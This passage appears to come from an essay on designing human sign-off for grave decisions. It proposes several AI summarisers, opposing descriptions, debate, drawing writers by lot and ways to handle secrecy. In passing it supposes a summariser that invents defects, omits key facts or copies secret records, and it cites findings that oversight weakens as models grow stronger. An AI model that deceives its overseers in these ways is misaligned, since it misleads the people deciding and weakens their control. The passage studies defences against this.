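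People who are unsure seem especially open to arguments from either side. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own view. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. An approver with an unfamiliar 300-page file is usually unsure. The problem may also grow as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

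### Cost and delay

Running five summarisers instead of one takes little extra time, but the time people spend judging is a larger burden. Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on each task. At that rate, if 25 requests a week each needed a debate before five signers, the signers would spend about 23 hours a week on them between them. The children's hospital spent 107 hours on every thousand double-checks.

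An organisation can avoid most of this by giving only one of the five signers an independent description and leaving the others with the shared summary. If a single objection blocks the action, a dangerous request then passes 2.8% of the time instead of 10.0%. Writing three more summaries, so that each signer has her own, would lower this to 0.17%, which may be worthwhile for a missile strike but hardly for a small grant. If three consents are enough, the one independent signer can't stop the request when the shared summary omits the fact that makes it dangerous, because the other four outvote her.

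Some decisions, such as those of a commander under attack, allow no time for three rounds of debate, but a rule-built description takes no longer to read than a summary. An organisation could also prepare opposing descriptions in advance for types of action it expects, such as strikes near schools.

### Confusion and manufactured doubt

Five accounts of one file will disagree, and signers may trust the one they like best or ignore them all, as the fact-checkers may have done. A clerk or a program could list the points on which the accounts differ and quote the relevant passage of the source record beside each.

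Disagreements between accounts also give a rough estimate of how many facts all of them miss. Biologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. If one account of the bridge contains 20 important facts and another contains 18, with 15 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24. Together the accounts contain 23, so both probably miss about one. If summarisers tend to skip the same facts, the true total is higher.

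A more serious objection is that someone can use this system to stop a good action by manufacturing doubt about it. Suppose that a summariser invents a serious defect in 3% of acceptable requests and that, as before, signers who read about it object 80% of the time. If any objection blocks the action, signers stop 3% of good requests with a shared summary and 11% with separate summaries. If three consents are enough, they stop only about 0.01% with separate summaries. Letting any objection block the action protects best against omissions, but it is also the easiest rule to abuse.

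Opponents can be persuasive even when they are wrong. In 140 sessions of Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a judge started with the right answer and heard an adviser argue for the wrong one. About half of those judges ended up wrong. These judges heard only one side, so a signer should never receive an opposing description without the case for approval beside it.

Unlike an omission, an invented defect is quick to refute. To test a claim about a crack on page 150, a signer only has to open page 150. An objection could therefore pause an action instead of cancelling it, and the action could go ahead if the objector can't cite a page or the cited page doesn't support her. This works less well for doubts that no page can settle, such as a prediction that the bridge might fail in a hard winter.

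### Secrecy

Each additional writer of a description needs access to the source record. With human writers, more people need security clearance and a leak becomes more likely. AI summarisers can run inside the same secure network, but each model has its own supplier and software, and one compromised summariser could copy the record.

An opposing description would lose most of its benefit if its writer had less access to the secret material. Khan and colleagues' debaters made arguments that were useful to judges who couldn't read the story because the debaters could quote from all of it. A government could limit the risk to the secret by having a small permanent staff write the opposing descriptions and by using them only for the gravest actions. Signers already receive the secret account, so there is little reason to hide the summarisers' instructions from them, even if the public can't see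 those instructions.

### Who appoints the writers

If the transport department chooses all five summarisers, it effectively controls them all. Each signer's own office could choose one, but offices that share a computing department may end up with the same product. An inspector or a court could choose instead, but then anyone who wanted to control the approvals would again need to influence only one body.

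Drawing the summarisers by lot makes capture harder. If the city keeps ten approved summarisers and draws five for each request, a party that has secretly captured four of the ten would get at least three of the five places about 26% of the time. It could never get all five, so if all five signers must consent, at least one of them would always have a description from an uncaptured summariser.

The same body would also have to decide how to pay an opposing writer. A writer who earned a bonus for every blocked request would invent objections, and one whose contract depended on the department's goodwill would soon stop finding problems. A flat fee, with a later check on how many objections the source record supported, avoids both incentives. The city would also need to draw the summarisers after the department has submitted its file, since a department that knew who they were could write the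 file to suit them.
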